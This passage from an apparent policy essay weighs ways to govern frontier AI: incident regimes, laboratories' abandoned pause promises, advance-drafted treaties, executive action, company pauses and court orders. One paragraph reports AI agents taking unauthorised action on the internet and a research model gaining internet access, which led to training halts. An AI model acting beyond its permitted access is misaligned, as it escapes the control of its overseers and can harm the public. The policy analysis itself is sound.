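The parties still have to agree on the trigger, and the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to set red lines at all. Ortega (2025) suggests one way to address this in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24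 hours. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega's trigger adjusts to each model, so legislators don't have to predict which capability will be dangerous. But a developer that made vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. The agency would therefore have to reject weak arguments before release, and it and the developer could easily disagree about which ones were weak.

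A company may also break a promise to pause when the time comes. Suppose the promise earns the company public trust worth 8 units, and there is a 10% chance that it will have to pause and lose 50 units. The promise looks worthwhile because the expected loss is only 5. But once the trigger occurs, the company is certain to lose 50 if it pauses. If breaking the promise would lose it only 20 in trust, it will do so. It would keep the promise if a law raised the penalty for breaking it above 50, or if its rivals paused too and so reduced the loss from pausing to, say, 15.

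### What happened to the laboratories' promises

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. It implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later published similar frameworks.

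Anthropic kept the less demanding part of its promise. In May 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But on 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

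The promise had never been as firm as it sounded, because a footnote contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection.

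The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new version removed one threshold, which had required Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks acceptable if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic made this change about three months before it reported that its model was writing more than 80% of its new code, although writing code is only part of a researcher's work.

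Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, partly because it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep, but they note that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

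OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two leading companies retained their promises to add safeguards but reserved the right to keep pace with rivals. The example leads us to expect this when a company has to bear the burden of a pause alone. The companies' decisions do not show that a conditional commitment would fail if a law bound every competitor to it.

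### Drafts on the shelf and agreements that tighten

Governments can also write a treaty before they are ready to sign it. Chatham House recommends that states agree on the main obligations and wording of an AI treaty in calm times, and divide the text into parts that they can adapt to whatever crisis occurs. They could wait until the treaty is about to take effect to decide how to enforce it, how to share burdens and how far to limit sovereignty.

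Chatham House gives the example of an amendment that added HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, to the ozone treaty. The United States led work on a full draft, which was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The draft saved time at the end, but negotiators still had to settle on different timetables for rich and poor countries. Several governments had been asking for such an amendment since 2009, and the US Senate did not approve it until 2022.

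A draft treaty thus gives governments something ready to use in a crisis, which matters a good deal. But Fearon expects states to hold out over the very questions that Chatham House would leave until last. Those states may settle faster if the crisis makes them more impatient for a deal, but a state whose position it strengthens may want to reopen the draft.

Rules for AI can be drafted before governments are interested in them. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends writing blueprints now for rules that are not politically possible, because interest in AI safety rises and falls. She also suggests preparing for AI-related crises in general, which governments have reason to do whatever they think of the most extreme risks.

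Governments can take the first step more easily if an agreement starts weak and tightens later, as the ozone treaty did. Amodei proposes something similar for AI. He has moved from supporting disclosure laws to asking for mandatory testing, and says that stricter controls may have to follow if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He does not say what evidence should trigger those controls, so legislators would probably have to negotiate each step separately.

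Legislators can avoid a fresh negotiation by writing the later steps into the first law. On the scale used earlier, suppose a law sets AI rules at 3 and raises them automatically to 5 after two years. A president at 1 can't stop the increase without the consent of a median legislator at 5, who will refuse. But the same president has to sign the original law and will see the increase coming. And if a majority turns against the increase, it can postpone the date, as the EU did.

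| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What the parties may still fight over |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Agreeing despite different forecasts | Whether the trigger has occurred, and whether to pay when it has |
| Treaty drafted in advance | Acting quickly in a crisis | Costs, inspections and enforcement |
| Agreement that tightens | Taking the first step | Where the later steps lead, and whether to delay them |

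### Acting on existing authority

When the Trump administration began holding back models after Claude Mythos, officials did within weeks or months what a testing law would probably have taken years to do. But with so few published rules, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were treating companies equally.

Amodei welcomed a larger role for the government but wanted it to have the power to block a model only because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Chatham House suggests that governments define in advance what triggers their emergency powers, and that courts limit how officials use them.

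A president can end executive action as quickly as it began. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Companies can act even faster, because they need nobody's consent to stop their own work. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September Anthropic had also halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

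On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

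These pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down alone, which we would not expect from the argument about competition. But they were short. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months that Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued. No outsider can make the company extend the delay, and Amodei said that only a law could ensure wide compliance.

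Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies often then took more interest in the practice. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a poor bargain if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

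OpenAI's response shows how a rival can accept the general aim but choose a different measure. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman responded within hours of Amodei's essay by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become, rather than simply matching Anthropic's delay.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked for a court order, which needs neither a new law nor the consent of Congress or the president. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but usually only if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. This is easier to show for a product that has already injured people than for a model that might escape control next year. An order would bind only the company in the case, and a higher court could overturn it.

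| Route | Time to first effect | Who decides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Weeks | The president and officials | The same president or the next one reverses it |
| Company pause | Days | The company's leaders | The company resumes |
| Court order | Days to years | A judge applying existing law | An appeal or a settlement |
| Law | Usually more than a year | Elected legislators | A new law, or a court ruling against it |

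Elected legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a law usually lasts longer than the alternatives. Quick action under existing authority is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure, for instance to hold back one dangerous model while legislators debate a general rule. Such action can also make the general rule easier to pass, because a company whose releases depend on unpublished decisions has a reason to prefer written standards. But if officials and companies handle each new alarm well enough on their own, legislators will feel less pressure to write those standards.
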